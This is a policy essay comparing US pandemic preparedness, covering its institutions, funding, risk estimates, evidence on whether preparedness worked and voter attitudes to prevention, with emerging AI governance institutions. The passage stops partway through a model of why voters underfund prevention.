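# Pandemic preparedness policy and AI governance: what happens to proposals against rare, severe risks

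## What pandemic preparedness is and why AI policy is compared with it

Pandemic preparedness is what a government does before an outbreak so that it can detect the disease, limit its spread and treat the people who catch it. It includes surveillance, stockpiles, vaccine capacity, written plans and trained staff. Much of this goes unused in most years, so it is awkward to ask a legislature to fund it. American presidents and health officials have been asking since at least 1976, when Gerald Ford set out to vaccinate the whole country against a new strain of flu. Some of what they asked for still exists, some did well for a few years and then declined, and some was never funded.

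People who work on the risks of advanced AI have taken an interest in this record since about 2020. Like advocates of pandemic preparedness, they want governments to spend money and create offices ahead of a disaster that may not come, and pandemic policy is one of the few areas where they can see how such requests turn out.

### What a preparedness proposal asks for

Proposals are usually requests for some mix of people, money, legal authority, stored goods and plans. All five appear in the main US preparedness statute, the Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act of 2006 (PAHPA), which the Congressional Research Service summarises in *Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act* (2025). The people include medical teams that the federal government can lend to states that request them. Much of the money goes to state health departments and hospitals as grants. The legal powers include temporarily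 reassigning some state and local staff during a declared emergency. The stored goods range from smallpox vaccine to protective equipment, and the federal health department must publish a national strategy every four years.

Response is what happens once people are falling ill. It draws on many of the same things, and the difference is mostly one of time. Take medical countermeasures, the vaccines, drugs, tests and protective equipment that doctors and officials use against an outbreak or a biological attack. These "don't appear overnight", as the federal preparedness agency puts it in ASPR's *The PHEMCE Ensures Effective Medical Countermeasure Coordination* (2026), and the route to one is long:

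1. The Department of Homeland Security and the intelligence agencies judge what an enemy might release, while specialists in human and animal disease consider where a new pathogen might emerge. Officials turn this into a list of priority threats.
2. The National Institutes of Health pays for the basic research.
3. A separate agency, BARDA, works with companies on the later and more expensive stages of development, and sometimes buys the product.
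4. The Food and Drug Administration oversees whether it is safe and whether it works.

Governments can shorten this path in an emergency, as the United States did for COVID-19 vaccines in 2020 with Operation Warp Speed, but that doesn't help a hospital that has no masks on the first day.

Preparing for a pandemic can be hard to distinguish from responding to one. According to the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library, Ford announced his programme after a soldier had died of swine flu and scientists had urged him to act. There was no pandemic at the time, and none followed.

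### Who does the work

Congress passes the laws and approves the funding. In the White House, the National Security Council (NSC) coordinates agencies on security matters. The first Trump administration dismantled the NSC's pandemic team and the Biden administration restored it, according to Just Security's *A Pandemic Isn't the Only Kind of "Catastrophic Risk"* (2021). In December 2022 Congress created a separate White House body, the Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy (OPPR), which is now in the U.S. Code. OPPR had 15 staff at its peak in 2024 and a single health official in July 2026, according to NOTUS's *The White House Is Back in the Pandemic Preparedness Game. Barely*. A White House spokesperson told NOTUS that three councils, including the NSC, were handling pandemic preparedness together.

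The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) does most of the daily work and leads the federal medical response to emergencies. Four parts of HHS matter here.

- **ASPR**, the Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response, coordinates that response and manages most of the spending on countermeasures.
- **BARDA**, the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority, sits inside ASPR and pays companies to develop countermeasures that have no ordinary market. Few hospitals would buy an anthrax drug on their own account.
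- **The Strategic National Stockpile**, also under ASPR, holds medicines and supplies as a stopgap for when normal supply runs short.
- **CDC**, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, watches for outbreaks and passes a large share of its budget on to state and local health departments.

In the United States, state and local governments are supposed to lead in an emergency. Federal agencies generally step in when a state is overwhelmed, needs expertise it lacks, or faces something that crosses many borders. A federal preparedness programme is therefore often a grant to another body, such as a state or local government.

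The sums are modest by federal budget standards. According to the operating plan from ASPR (2026), BARDA had $1.05 billion for 2026, the stockpile had $1 billion, and Project BioShield, a fund for buying countermeasures against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, had $850 million.

### Three kinds of money

CDC is a convenient example because it receives all three kinds of federal funding. The Congressional Research Service's *Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) Funding Overview* (2026) gives the amounts for fiscal year 2026 (October 2025 to September 2026).

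The largest part of the core budget, $7.706 billion, was *annual appropriation*, money that Congress must approve each year in competition with other spending. Another $1.398 billion was *mandatory funding*, which a standing law provides without a new vote each year. It came from the Prevention and Public Health Fund, created by the Affordable Care Act of 2010. The schedule in that law raised the whole fund from $1.3 billion in 2025 to $1.525 billion in 2026, so the increase did not depend on that year's budget negotiations. Congress still directs which programmes the fund pays for, however, and automatic cuts were due to take $87 million out of it in 2026.

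The third kind is the *emergency supplemental*, extra money that Congress approves during a crisis, usually outside the normal budget limits and for a limited time. CDC received substantial sums this way for COVID-19, while annual funding for its core programmes stayed between roughly $6.5 billion and $8 billion from 2011 to 2021, before adjusting for inflation.

A statute like PAHPA mostly *authorises* programmes, which means it permits spending, but Congress must then appropriate the money. Congress can also keep funding a programme after its authorisation expires. Many PAHPA authorisations ran out in September 2023, and Congress continued to fund several of the programmes, including hospital grants.

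A dollar figure in this field can also mean what officials think they need, what the president requests, or what Congress votes, and these amounts differ widely. In April 2026 the administration asked Congress for $3.337 billion for ASPR in fiscal 2027, about $356 million less than the year before, according to ASPR's *Justification of Estimates for Appropriations Committee* (2026). Three months later, ASPR's *Public Health Emergency Medical Countermeasures Enterprise Multiyear Budget* (2026) put the need for countermeasure work across four health agencies at $66.9 billion over 2025 to 2029. Its covering letter calls this figure "indicative of the assessed need" and says it does not replace the president's budget. For the three years still to be funded, flat funding would provide $20 billion, $33.5 billion less than the stated need, according to *Federal health agencies say they need a big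 funding bump*, from CIDRAP, the University of Minnesota's infectious disease centre. An agency's estimate of its own needs is not neutral evidence of what the country should spend, but it does show how far professional advice and the budget request can differ, even when both come from the same office in the same year.

### Proposals from Ford to the second Trump term

The table below includes both presidential requests and laws that Congress passed during a president's term, since preparedness policy has come from both. The dates for the Ford entry are from the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library's *Background on the Swine Flu Immunization Program of 1976*. The Carter entry covers what remained of the same programme. Joseph Califano, Carter's new health secretary, recalls in his introduction to Neustadt and Fineberg's *The Swine Flu Affair* that he had to decide within two weeks of taking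 office whether to release flu vaccine that the government had withheld over a suspected side effect.

| Administration | Main proposal | What became of it | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ford, 1974–77 | Swine flu vaccine for everyone, 1976 ($135 million) | Congress paid; vaccination stopped after eleven weeks | Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library |
| Carter, 1977–81 | Decision on the withheld flu vaccine, 1977 | Swine flu programme ended that March | Neustadt and Fineberg |
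| Reagan, 1981–89 | Power to declare a public health emergency, 1983 | Still law, with amendments | Congressional Research Service |
| G. H. W. Bush, 1989–93 | No entry in the legislative history, which goes from 1983 to 2000 | – | Congressional Research Service |
| Clinton, 1993–2001 | National stockpile of medicines, 1990s | Survives as the Strategic National Stockpile | Just Security |
| G. W. Bush, 2001–09 | PAHPA, 2006 | Passed; created BARDA | Congressional Research Service |
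| Obama, 2009–17 | PAHPA renewal, 2013; outbreak playbook | Renewal passed; playbook later disregarded | Congressional Research Service; Just Security |
| Trump, 2017–21 | PAHPA renewal, 2019 | Passed; many provisions expired by September 2023 | Congressional Research Service |
| Biden, 2021–25 | $65 billion plan, 2021; OPPR, 2022 | Little of the plan funded; OPPR empty from mid-2025 | NOTUS (on OPPR) |
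| Trump, from 2025 | End to federal hospital preparedness grants | Congress funded them for 2026; White House asked again for 2027 | ASPR |

Congress passed most of these measures in some form and rarely refused one outright. Any problems tended to come later, when a law needed renewing or an office needed staff.

### The younger institutions for AI risk

The equivalent list for AI starts in October 2023, when President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which divided the work among existing departments. Commerce was to develop voluntary standards for industry, Energy was to build ways of testing models, and Homeland Security was to study threats to critical infrastructure. The main specialist body has been part of the Commerce Department throughout, under three names.

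| Year | Body | Role or change |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Commerce, Energy and Homeland Security departments | AI risk duties under Executive Order 14110, which President Trump revoked in 2025 |
| 2023 | US AI Safety Institute | New Commerce Department body for testing advanced AI |
| 2025 | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Successor to the institute |
| 2026 | CAISSI | The same centre, renamed again |

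### Why people compare the two

A severe pandemic and an AI catastrophe would both do enormous harm. Hardly any official serving before 2020 had lived through a severe pandemic, and there has never been an AI catastrophe. In both fields, the warnings come from specialists whose reasoning most voters can't check. These specialists want money spent now for a benefit that nobody sees, because an outbreak that good surveillance stopped early looks much like one that was never going to spread.

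Such risks are usually called *low-probability, high-impact*, meaning that they are unlikely in any one year but would do very great harm. The label doesn't perfectly fit either pandemics or AI. A pandemic is much more likely over a lifetime than in any one year, and some AI researchers don't consider an AI catastrophe improbable. Akash Wasil, an AI policy researcher, reports in *Not Just (Computer) Viruses*, published in the Georgetown Security Studies Review, that Paul Christiano, who had just become head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 50%.

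Wasil's 2024 article is one of several that make the comparison at length, for different purposes. Victoria Krakovna, an AI safety researcher, drew on the first months of COVID-19 in *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff* (2020). Governments had experience of earlier epidemics, at least a month of warning in the West, and a chance to agree early that there was a problem, but Krakovna argued that most of them wasted all three. She saw no reason to expect better if advanced AI arrives gradually, unless institutions improve first. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026), from the London institute Chatham House, also treats the pandemic as a warning but focuses on international cooperation. It describes COVID-19 as a crisis with the scale and urgency to force cooperation that nonetheless produced "little or no durable international architecture".

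Wasil saw the Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy (OPPR), created by American pandemic law, as a model for AI policy. He valued its drills, its role in settling which agency does what, and its direct line to the president. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) developed the idea into a programme for detecting and preparing for "time-sensitive national security threats relating to AI". OPPR was a reasonable model on paper, but by mid-2025 it had no staff, so anyone who borrows the design also has to explain how the new office would survive.

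Not everyone accepts that the two problems are alike. Wasil himself concedes that scientists understand pathogens far better than they understand frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. At least one early reader of Krakovna's post thought that a virus that appears suddenly was a poor analogy for a technology that improves gradually.

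## How large pandemic risk is and whether preparation reduces the harm

The case for spending money before an outbreak depends on how much harm pandemics do on average and how much of that harm preparation would prevent. Researchers have made more progress on estimating the first than the second. COVID-19 then tested preparedness in practice, and the country at the top of the best-known preparedness ranking had more deaths per capita than its peers.

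### Expected annual loss and "low probability"

Insurers handle rare disasters by averaging. The *expected annual loss* is the yearly probability of each size of disaster multiplied by its cost, summed over all sizes:

expected annual loss = (p₁ × L₁) + (p₂ × L₂) + (p₃ × L₃) + …

Expected annual loss is the sum of p × L over disasters of every size, where L is the loss in deaths or dollars and p is the chance of a disaster of that size in the coming year. A disease that kills 100,000 people every year has the same expected annual loss as a pandemic with a 1 percent yearly chance of killing 10 million, even though the pandemic kills nobody in most years. *Pandemic risk* (Fan, Jamison and Summers, 2018) applied this method to influenza so that governments could compare frequent, small outbreaks with rare, enormous ones.

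*Estimated Future Mortality from Pathogens of Epidemic and Pandemic Potential*, a chapter by Madhav, Oppenheim and colleagues in the World Bank's 2025 volume on pandemics, puts the chance of a respiratory pandemic that kills at least 10 million people at 4.2 percent a year. The Center for Global Development, a Washington think tank, has used the same figures to argue against calling COVID-19 a "once in a century" event. At 4.2 percent a year, the chance of going ten years without such a pandemic is (1 − 0.042)¹⁰, or about 65 percent, so the chance of at least one is about 35 percent. For a yearly probability p, the chance of at least one in n years is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

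Glennerster, Snyder and Tan (2023) estimated a lower risk in *Calculating the Costs and Benefits of Advance Preparations for Future Pandemics*. They found that a pandemic at least as severe as COVID-19 occurs about once every 105 years. The table applies the formula to both estimates, and its last row covers roughly a human lifetime.

| Period | At least 10 million deaths (Madhav and colleagues) | At least as severe as COVID-19 (Glennerster and colleagues) |
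|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 4.2% | 1% |
| 4 years | 16% | 4% |
| 10 years | 35% | 9% |
| 25 years | 66% | 21% |
| 73 years | 96% | 50% |

Both columns assume that the risk stays constant and that each year is independent of the last.

A severe pandemic is therefore unlikely next year, but not over a lifetime. On either estimate, a president will probably finish a four-year term without one. The estimates differ on whether one is likely during the life of an office or a vaccine factory meant to last 25 years.

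### Where the probabilities come from

The simplest method is to count. In September 2019 the White House's economists put the yearly chance of pandemic influenza at 4 percent, because there had been four influenza pandemics in the previous hundred years. That is a reasonable starting point, but four events are very few. By the standard statistical formula for rare events, a count of four in a century is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1 to 10 percent a year. (For AI catastrophes there is no count at all.)

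Glennerster and colleagues used a longer record, compiled by Marani and others, of 476 significant epidemics since 1600, 271 of them with usable data on deaths and duration. They used the centuries of data to estimate how severe epidemics tend to be, and the last 20 years to estimate how often they occur under modern conditions, with antibiotics and better hospitals but also more contact with wild animals. A detectable epidemic occurred in seven of those 20 years. The fitted curve implies that about 2.7 percent of epidemics are as intense as COVID-19, so the yearly chance of such an epidemic is 7/20 × 2.7 percent, or a little under 1 percent.

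Madhav and colleagues thought that history was too small a sample and built a simulation instead, as insurers do for hurricanes and earthquakes. The procedure has four steps:

1. For each uncertain quantity, such as how easily a virus spreads, the modellers set a range of plausible values and their probabilities.
2. The computer draws one value for each and starts an outbreak.
3. A model of the world's population, travel, medical technology and likely countermeasures follows the outbreak until transmission stops.
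4. Millions of repetitions produce an *event catalogue*, which covers 100,000 simulated versions of next year.

A 4.2 percent chance means that a pandemic killing at least 10 million people began in about 4,200 of those 100,000 years. Across the whole catalogue, respiratory pandemics cause an average of 2.5 million deaths a year, with influenza causing nearly twice as many as new coronaviruses.

The two methods disagree by more than the difference between their headline numbers. Madhav and colleagues put the probability of a pandemic with COVID-19's death toll at 2 to 3 percent a year, but in their results that probability corresponds to roughly 22 million to 35 million deaths. They estimate that COVID-19 directly caused only 11 million to 12 million deaths in 2020 and 2021, so the probability depends on which death toll is used. Glennerster and colleagues used a total of 21.3 million and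 estimated a probability of 1 percent a year. At about that death toll, Madhav and colleagues' simulation gives nearly 3 percent. Part of the gap may come from the 20-year window, during which epidemics were infrequent by historical standards. Glennerster and colleagues took this as a sign of medical progress, but Madhav and colleagues cite studies finding that spillovers from animals are becoming more common, and they consider their figure a lower bound.

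They have some grounds for that, because their simulations leave out laboratory accidents, biological attacks, bacterial diseases and undiscovered pathogens. But the simulations also leave out any future benefit from newer vaccine technology or better surveillance.

### Why a few extreme events dominate

Pandemics have a *heavy-tailed* distribution, in which very large events are rare but much more common than the ordinary ones would suggest. Human height does not, since nobody is ten times taller than average. On the curve that Glennerster and colleagues used, an epidemic ten times as intense as another is about a fifth as likely. The larger epidemics therefore contribute about twice as much to average deaths, because they kill ten times as many people at a fifth of the frequency, and the next size up contributes even more.

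If this curve were taken literally, the average would keep growing until the pandemic had killed everyone. Glennerster and colleagues therefore capped it at 17.8 deaths per thousand people per year, the highest credible estimate for the 1918 influenza. When they removed the cap, the expected annual loss more than doubled.

The simulated catalogue has the same shape. About half of its events kill an average of 120 people. Only 1.4 percent of events kill more than 50 million, but they account for 68 percent of deaths. Events that kill fewer than 8 million account for about 3 percent. Preparation that works only in a mild pandemic can therefore reduce very little of the expected loss, which is why Fan and colleagues urged governments to plan above all for a severe influenza pandemic.

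It also means that the total rests mostly on the events with the least evidence. Madhav and colleagues acknowledge that in a massive pandemic, governments might respond so forcefully that fewer people die than the model predicts, or society might collapse and far more might die. Their published confidence intervals cover only sampling variation within their catalogue, not the possibility that the model itself is wrong.

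### From deaths to dollars

Fan and colleagues estimated that influenza pandemics kill an average of 720,000 people a year and cost about $500 billion a year, or 0.6 percent of global income. Earlier studies had counted mainly lost income, which comes to about $80 billion. Most of the rest is the value of the lives lost, which economists infer from how much extra pay or compensation people want for accepting a slightly higher risk of death. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that this method is controversial, partly because it assigns a higher value to the lives of richer people. As a share of income, the burden still falls hardest on poorer countries, at 1.6 percent in lower-middle-income countries compared with 0.3 percent in rich ones. The figure for rich countries could support an argument that the United States has been right to put other priorities first.

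Glennerster and colleagues covered all pandemics and added the future earnings that children lose when schools close. They estimated an expected annual loss of $712 billion worldwide, with deaths making up 73 percent. They then calculated the value of building vaccine factories in advance.

In their model, the world spends $60 billion up front and $5 billion a year afterwards for enough capacity to vaccinate 70 percent of humanity within six months. During COVID-19, even with Operation Warp Speed, producing that much vaccine took roughly two years after the virus was detected. Building in advance gets the world to 70 percent about seven months sooner than a fairly competent alternative in which governments wait for the pandemic, then build as fast as they can and start production before the trials are finished. The net gain is $504 billion, counting only the next significant pandemic. If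 the United States acted alone, its gain would be $61 billion, or $183 per person.

Companies won't build this capacity on their own, because they can't charge what it is worth. COVID-19 vaccines sold for $6 to $40, but Glennerster and colleagues cite an estimate that the social value of a year's capacity was $5,800 per course in early 2021.

### Discounting and doubts about effectiveness

Results like these depend heavily on the *discount rate*, the yearly percentage by which economists mark down future costs and benefits. Glennerster and colleagues assume that losses grow along with income per person, at a rate y of 1.6 percent a year. They convert this growing stream of losses into a single level figure with a formula in which r is the discount rate:

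level annual loss = expected loss this year × r ÷ (r − y)

With r at 4 percent, the multiplier is 1.67, and an expected loss of about $427 billion this year becomes the headline $712 billion. With r at 2 percent, the multiplier is 5 and the result is $2.1 trillion. The assumptions about pandemics are the same in both cases, and the second figure is larger only because a lower discount rate gives more weight to future losses.

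| Change to the assumptions of Glennerster and colleagues | Expected annual loss | Gain from building in advance |
|---|---|---|
| None | $712 billion | $504 billion |
| Discount rate of 2% instead of 4% | $2,136 billion | $1,045 billion |
| Discount rate of 6% | $582 billion | $328 billion |
| Pandemics half as likely | $356 billion | $293 billion |
| No cap on severity | $1,486 billion | $1,255 billion |
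| Vaccines can prevent 30% of the remaining harm instead of 50% | $712 billion | $288 billion |

The programme pays for itself in every row. Glennerster and colleagues also changed individual assumptions until it no longer did, which required making pandemics 20 times rarer or cutting the share of harm that vaccines can prevent to 3 percent. This is good evidence that the conclusion doesn't depend on any one number. It is weaker evidence that the conclusion would hold if several assumptions were wrong at once, because each test changed only one. Reserve capacity may also fail when it is needed. In 2021 the American manufacturer Emergent BioSolutions, which had contracts to keep capacity in reserve, contaminated Johnson & Johnson's COVID-19 vaccine. Glennerster and colleagues mention the case and recommend that reserve factories make other vaccines between pandemics to expose faults.

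The Council of Economic Advisers, part of the first Trump White House, made a similar argument in *Mitigating the Impact of Pandemic Influenza through Vaccine Innovation* (2019), three months before COVID-19 appeared. Most American influenza vaccine came from viruses grown in chicken eggs, which takes six months or more. The Council estimated that an influenza pandemic would cost the United States between $413 billion and $3.79 trillion, depending on the virus, and that having vaccine available at the outset would save $730 billion in an average pandemic. With a 4 percent chance of a pandemic each year, the expected saving is $29 billion a year.

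Almost all of this value depends on speed. In the first 12 weeks, each week of delay costs $41 billion. After 39 weeks a vaccine is worth nothing because the pandemic is already over. A more effective vaccine that arrived just as late would be of little use. However, the $29 billion figure assumes that vaccine is available instantly, which no technology could achieve in 2019. It is an upper limit on what the country should spend on faster production, and it gives little indication of how much time a given sum would save.

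The largest figures are in *Responding to Pandemic Risk*, the opening chapter of the World Bank volume, where Sharma, Bertozzi and colleagues report a comparison between a vaccine developed in 100 days and one that takes a year. In a pandemic that would otherwise kill 38 million people, the faster vaccine prevents 99 percent of the deaths and saves $53.7 trillion. These savings depend on having enough factories to make the vaccine. They aren't comparable with the annual averages above because they are for a pandemic that has already begun.

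Vaccine capacity is also the easiest kind of preparation to model. There is much less evidence on surveillance, contact tracing or hospital plans. Sharma and colleagues say that economic evaluations remain limited, and their list of priorities rests largely on expert opinion. They cite an estimate that preventing viruses from passing from animals to humans would cost $20 billion to $30 billion a year, but nobody is sure how well the measures would work. An official would therefore have better grounds for declining to fund the whole list than for declining to fund vaccine factories.

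### Did the best-prepared countries do better?

In October 2019 the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security published the Global Health Security Index, which ranked the United States first. The index scored countries on how well they could prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks, and on their health systems, compliance with international norms and general vulnerability.

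In 2020 and 2021 the United States had 28 more deaths per 10,000 people than normal, according to World Health Organization estimates that Madhav and colleagues reproduce. The figure was 19 for the world and 18 for the North Atlantic, their term for a group of rich countries that excludes the United States.

One country's result could be due to chance, so researchers tested the index across many countries. *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score*, one of the first of these tests, covered deaths up to July 2020. It found a correlation of 0.82 between the index and the World Health Organization's own evaluations of countries (1 would be perfect agreement), but only 0.31 between the index and deaths. According to *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse*, most tests published by 2022 had found that the index failed to predict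 deaths, and several had found that countries with higher scores had *more* deaths.

The most thorough test was *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues, Lancet, 2022), which examined infection rates and the share of infected people who died in 177 countries from January 2020 to September 2021. Preparedness scores had no meaningful relationship with either measure, but infection rates were lower where people trusted their government and one another.

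There are two main reasons to doubt the early negative results. First, countries with weak health systems miss many deaths, so comparing reported deaths makes these countries look more successful than they were. India's excess deaths in 2020 and 2021 were ten times its reported COVID-19 deaths, while the American ratio was only 1.1. Second, poorer countries tend to have younger populations, and COVID-19 mostly killed old people.

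Like others, Ledesma, Papanicolas and colleagues (2024), in *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness*, found no link between the index and reported deaths. After they adjusted for under-reporting and age, higher scores were associated with about 10 percent fewer deaths. The effect is modest, and its range of uncertainty just reaches zero. One author works at the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which co-produces the index. The adjustments also don't refute the Lancet study, because Bollyky and colleagues used estimated infections and fatality rates rather than raw counts.

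The relationship between preparedness scores and deaths also depends on the date chosen. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, compared the larger European Union countries and the United Kingdom at several dates. Early in the pandemic, higher scores went with more deaths per head (a correlation of 0.52). By the end of 2020 there was no relationship, and by July 2021 higher scores went with fewer deaths (−0.55). The sample is small, and because vaccines had arrived by the last date, the reversal may reflect countries' ability to buy them as much as their preparation. Rich countries, with 19 percent of the world's adults, had secured more than half of all vaccine doses in advance.

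All of these studies compare whole countries, which differ in many ways. High-trust countries, for example, also tend to be rich and well governed. Even if trust did reduce infections, the Lancet study doesn't show how a government could build more of it before the next pandemic. Ledesma and colleagues can't show that raising a country's score by ten points would save lives, either. The studies do provide fairly good evidence that a high score is not a reliable sign that a country will cope.

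Part of the reason is that the index measures what a country has, not whether its leaders will use it. In 2020, American officials had a written outbreak playbook and disregarded it. Following a plan could also go wrong. According to Sharma and colleagues, many governments worked from influenza plans, which emphasised hand-washing, disinfecting surfaces and keeping people apart. In much of Europe and North America, advice on ventilation and masks came months later than in East Asia, despite growing evidence that the virus spread through the air. The plans also correctly assumed that travel restrictions would only delay an epidemic, but the delay turned out to be valuable.

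South Korea, Singapore and Taiwan acted early on incomplete evidence and had less transmission and economic disruption through 2020. This suggests that quick decisions matter a lot, but those governments also had laboratories and contact tracers to carry them out, so their success isn't a good argument against preparing.

These findings don't contradict the economic case for vaccine factories. A national score averages dozens of capacities, some of which may have been useless against this virus, so a weak result for the average is little evidence about any one of them. But it is a reason not to assume that spending labelled as preparedness will reduce deaths.

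### Research that could cause a pandemic

Critics of *gain-of-function* research think that some preparation can do much more harm than wasting money. In this debate, the term refers to experiments that make a pathogen more dangerous or more transmissible in order to study it. In the best-known examples, which became public in 2011, two laboratories made forms of H5N1 bird flu that spread through the air between ferrets. If such a virus escaped, it could cause the kind of disaster that the research was meant to help prevent.

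Expected deaths per year are one way to express the disagreement. Suppose, for illustration, that a research programme adds a one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of a pandemic that kills 10 million people, or 10,000 expected deaths a year. Madhav and colleagues calculate an average of 2.5 million pandemic deaths a year, so the programme would have to reduce those deaths by 0.4 percent to break even. It is as easy for a supporter to believe that it does as for an opponent to believe that the risk of escape is ten times higher. Neither has good data, because laboratories report accidents inconsistently, as Sharma and colleagues note, and it is hard to attribute any particular vaccine or early warning to such an experiment.

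Defenders of these experiments reply that the same mutations can arise in nature, without any containment, and that scientists need to know which ones to look for. H5N1 has since spread from wild birds to poultry and then to dairy cattle, and has shown mutations that could help it pass between people. Surveillance teams can recognise such mutations only if someone has worked out what they do. But the virus still spread widely through dairy herds after it was detected, because precautions on farms were poor and farmers stood to lose money from culls and trade bans.

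Sharma and colleagues support biological research if governments license laboratories, enforce safety standards and require laboratories to report every accident. They also want review boards to weigh risks against benefits before work begins. Under those rules, a government could reject the most dangerous experiments and still pay for masks, hospital surge plans and spare vaccine capacity, none of which requires making a virus more dangerous.

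## Why voters and officials neglect prevention

Spare vaccine factories may be worth several times their cost, yet elected officials mostly aren't competing to build them. Voters may not reward prevention, or may be unable to tell it from waste. People also misjudge rare events, and some of the benefit goes to other countries. The explanation matters because publicity could help if voters never hear about prevention, but not if they hear about it and don't trust it. Most of the evidence comes from statistical studies of floods and storms, since severe pandemics are too rare to study this way.

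### What voters reward

Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, examined five US presidential elections, from 1988 to 2004, in about 3,100 counties. For each county they added up federal disaster spending in the three years before the election. *Relief* was money spent after a disaster, such as payments to farmers who had lost crops. *Preparedness* was money spent beforehand on things like flood control and firefighter training. They then fitted this equation:

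incumbent party's vote share = county effect + year effect + a × damage + b × relief + c × preparedness + d × previous vote share

The county effect removes permanent differences between counties, and the year effect removes the national swing. The remaining variation shows whether a county moved towards the president's party when it received more money than usual. The model uses the logarithm of spending, so an extra dollar counts for more where spending was low.

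Relief spending won votes. An increase from $1 to $10 per person was associated with a gain of 0.77 percentage points in vote share, or roughly one extra vote for every $27,000. The effect of preparedness spending was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

Politicians behaved as if they knew that voters neglect prevention. From 1985 to 2004, the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on disaster relief and $195 million on preparedness. Counties that had voted for the president's party received more relief than others with similar damage, but not more preparedness money.

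Yet preparedness spending seems to have worked. Healy and Malhotra found that a 1 percent increase in it over two presidential terms reduced damage in the next term by about 0.105 percent. Damage averaged $47 billion a term, so an extra $6.7 million in spending saved about $49 million in that term, or a little over $7 per dollar spent. Including savings from later terms, discounted for interest and for wear on the flood defences, brings the total to about $15 per dollar.

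The $15 figure is less certain than its frequent repetition suggests. Given the standard error alone, the first-term saving could be anywhere from under $2 to about $13. The figure is also an average over projects that governments chose to fund, and the next project they fund may save less. None of the preparedness programmes in the data was for pandemics.

Healy and Malhotra tested several possible reasons why voters do not reward preparedness spending. Projects completed within one presidential term won no more votes than others, which suggests the reason is not that projects finish too late for the president who funded them to get credit. Larger projects won no more votes either. Voters rewarded relief spending only when it went directly to individuals, and not when it paid for something shared, such as clearing debris. This may help explain the result, because almost all preparedness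 spending is on shared goods. Only 0.4 percent went to individuals, which is too little to show whether voters would reward preparedness money paid directly to them.

### Do voters want prevention after all?

Surveys, however, suggest that voters support substantial spending on preparedness. Bechtel and Mannino (2021), in *Ready When the Big One Comes*, asked 2,618 Americans to divide $100 million between disaster preparedness and relief. The median respondent gave 48 percent to preparedness. Bechtel and Mannino stress that this is less than half, but the government's share was far smaller. By their count, federal relief spending from 1985 to 2010 was about thirty times preparedness spending.

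In a 2021 survey of 2,932 Americans reported in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (Gilens, Mendelberg and Short, 2024), 69 percent wanted the government to put prevention ahead of relief and 20 percent wanted the opposite. Most Trump voters and most people with little trust in government also chose prevention, and most in each group thought the government should have spent more on preparing for a pandemic before COVID-19. The survey took place during the pandemic, but a second one in 2023 still found a strong preference for prevention, and respondents supported it about as much for public health disasters as for natural ones.

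They also asked respondents about an imaginary governor seeking re-election. In some versions the governor had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for prevention or relief, and in others had declined to. Spending more on prevention helped the governor about three times as much as spending more on relief.

These findings are compatible with the election results. Healy and Malhotra measured votes, while the surveys measured preferences, and a voter can want flood control without knowing that the president paid for any. Gilens and colleagues told their respondents exactly what the governor had done. Real voters seldom get that information about prevention, but they do get it about relief, because relief follows a disaster that is already in the news.

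Some direct evidence supports this. In the late 1990s, the federal disaster agency FEMA's Project Impact programme gave 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million and involved local businesses and leaders in the work. Between 1996 and 2000, the Democratic vote held up 1.9 points better in those counties than elsewhere. Healy and Malhotra treat this result as only suggestive, since the chosen communities may have differed in other ways.

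Voters also tend to approve prevention when it is on the ballot. Gilens and colleagues found 11 general-election referendums between 1990 and 2022 that state legislatures had put forward on disaster preparedness alone. Voters passed nine of them (82 percent), compared with 75 percent of all general-election referendums put forward by state legislatures. Eleven referendums are too few to show that prevention is unusually popular, but the results are evidence against widespread hostility to it.

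Officials may underestimate voters' interest in preparedness. Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor (2022), in *Legislators do not harness voter support for disaster preparedness*, surveyed state legislators and the public. The public was equally interested in preparedness and relief, but legislators thought their constituents cared more about relief.

Even so, the surveys probably overstate how many votes prevention would win, because people choosing a president are also thinking about prices, abortion and immigration. Some politicians who act early do seem to lose support. Gagliarducci, Paserman and Patacchini (2019), in *Hurricanes, Climate Change Policies and Electoral Accountability*, found that members of Congress were more likely to back environmental regulation after a hurricane hit their district, and that this shift was associated with losses at the next election. Most of the members who shifted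 had safe seats, long experience or strong environmental records. But climate policy divides the parties much more than flood control does, so supporting other kinds of prevention may not lead to the same losses.

### When voters can't tell prevention from waste

In Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026), Nicholas Short, one of the three researchers behind the governor experiment, tells officials that they are wrong to fear a backlash. He adds conditions, including that the spending isn't wasteful. But voters usually can't check that, because a stockpile of useless drugs looks the same as a stockpile of useful ones until somebody needs them.

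Gailmard and Patty (2019), in *Preventing Prevention*, built a mathematical model around a related problem, that voters can't see politicians' motives. In their model, voters are fully rational and prevention still goes underfunded. A simpler version with invented numbers gives the idea:

1. Of every 100 officials, 70 are honest and 30 want to send contracts to their friends.
2. Each term, an official can fund a prevention project that costs 10. In one term out of five the project is useful and saves 30. Otherwise it saves nothing.
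3. The official knows whether the project is useful. Voters won't find out before the election.
4. To begin with, honest officials spend only when the project is useful, and self-serving officials always spend.

| | Spend | Don't spend |
|---|---|---|
| 70 honest officials | 14 | 56 |
| 30 self-serving officials | 30 | 0 |
| Share who are honest | 32% | 100% |

A voter who sees an official spend should conclude that the official is probably self-serving and choose the challenger, who has a 70 percent chance of being honest.

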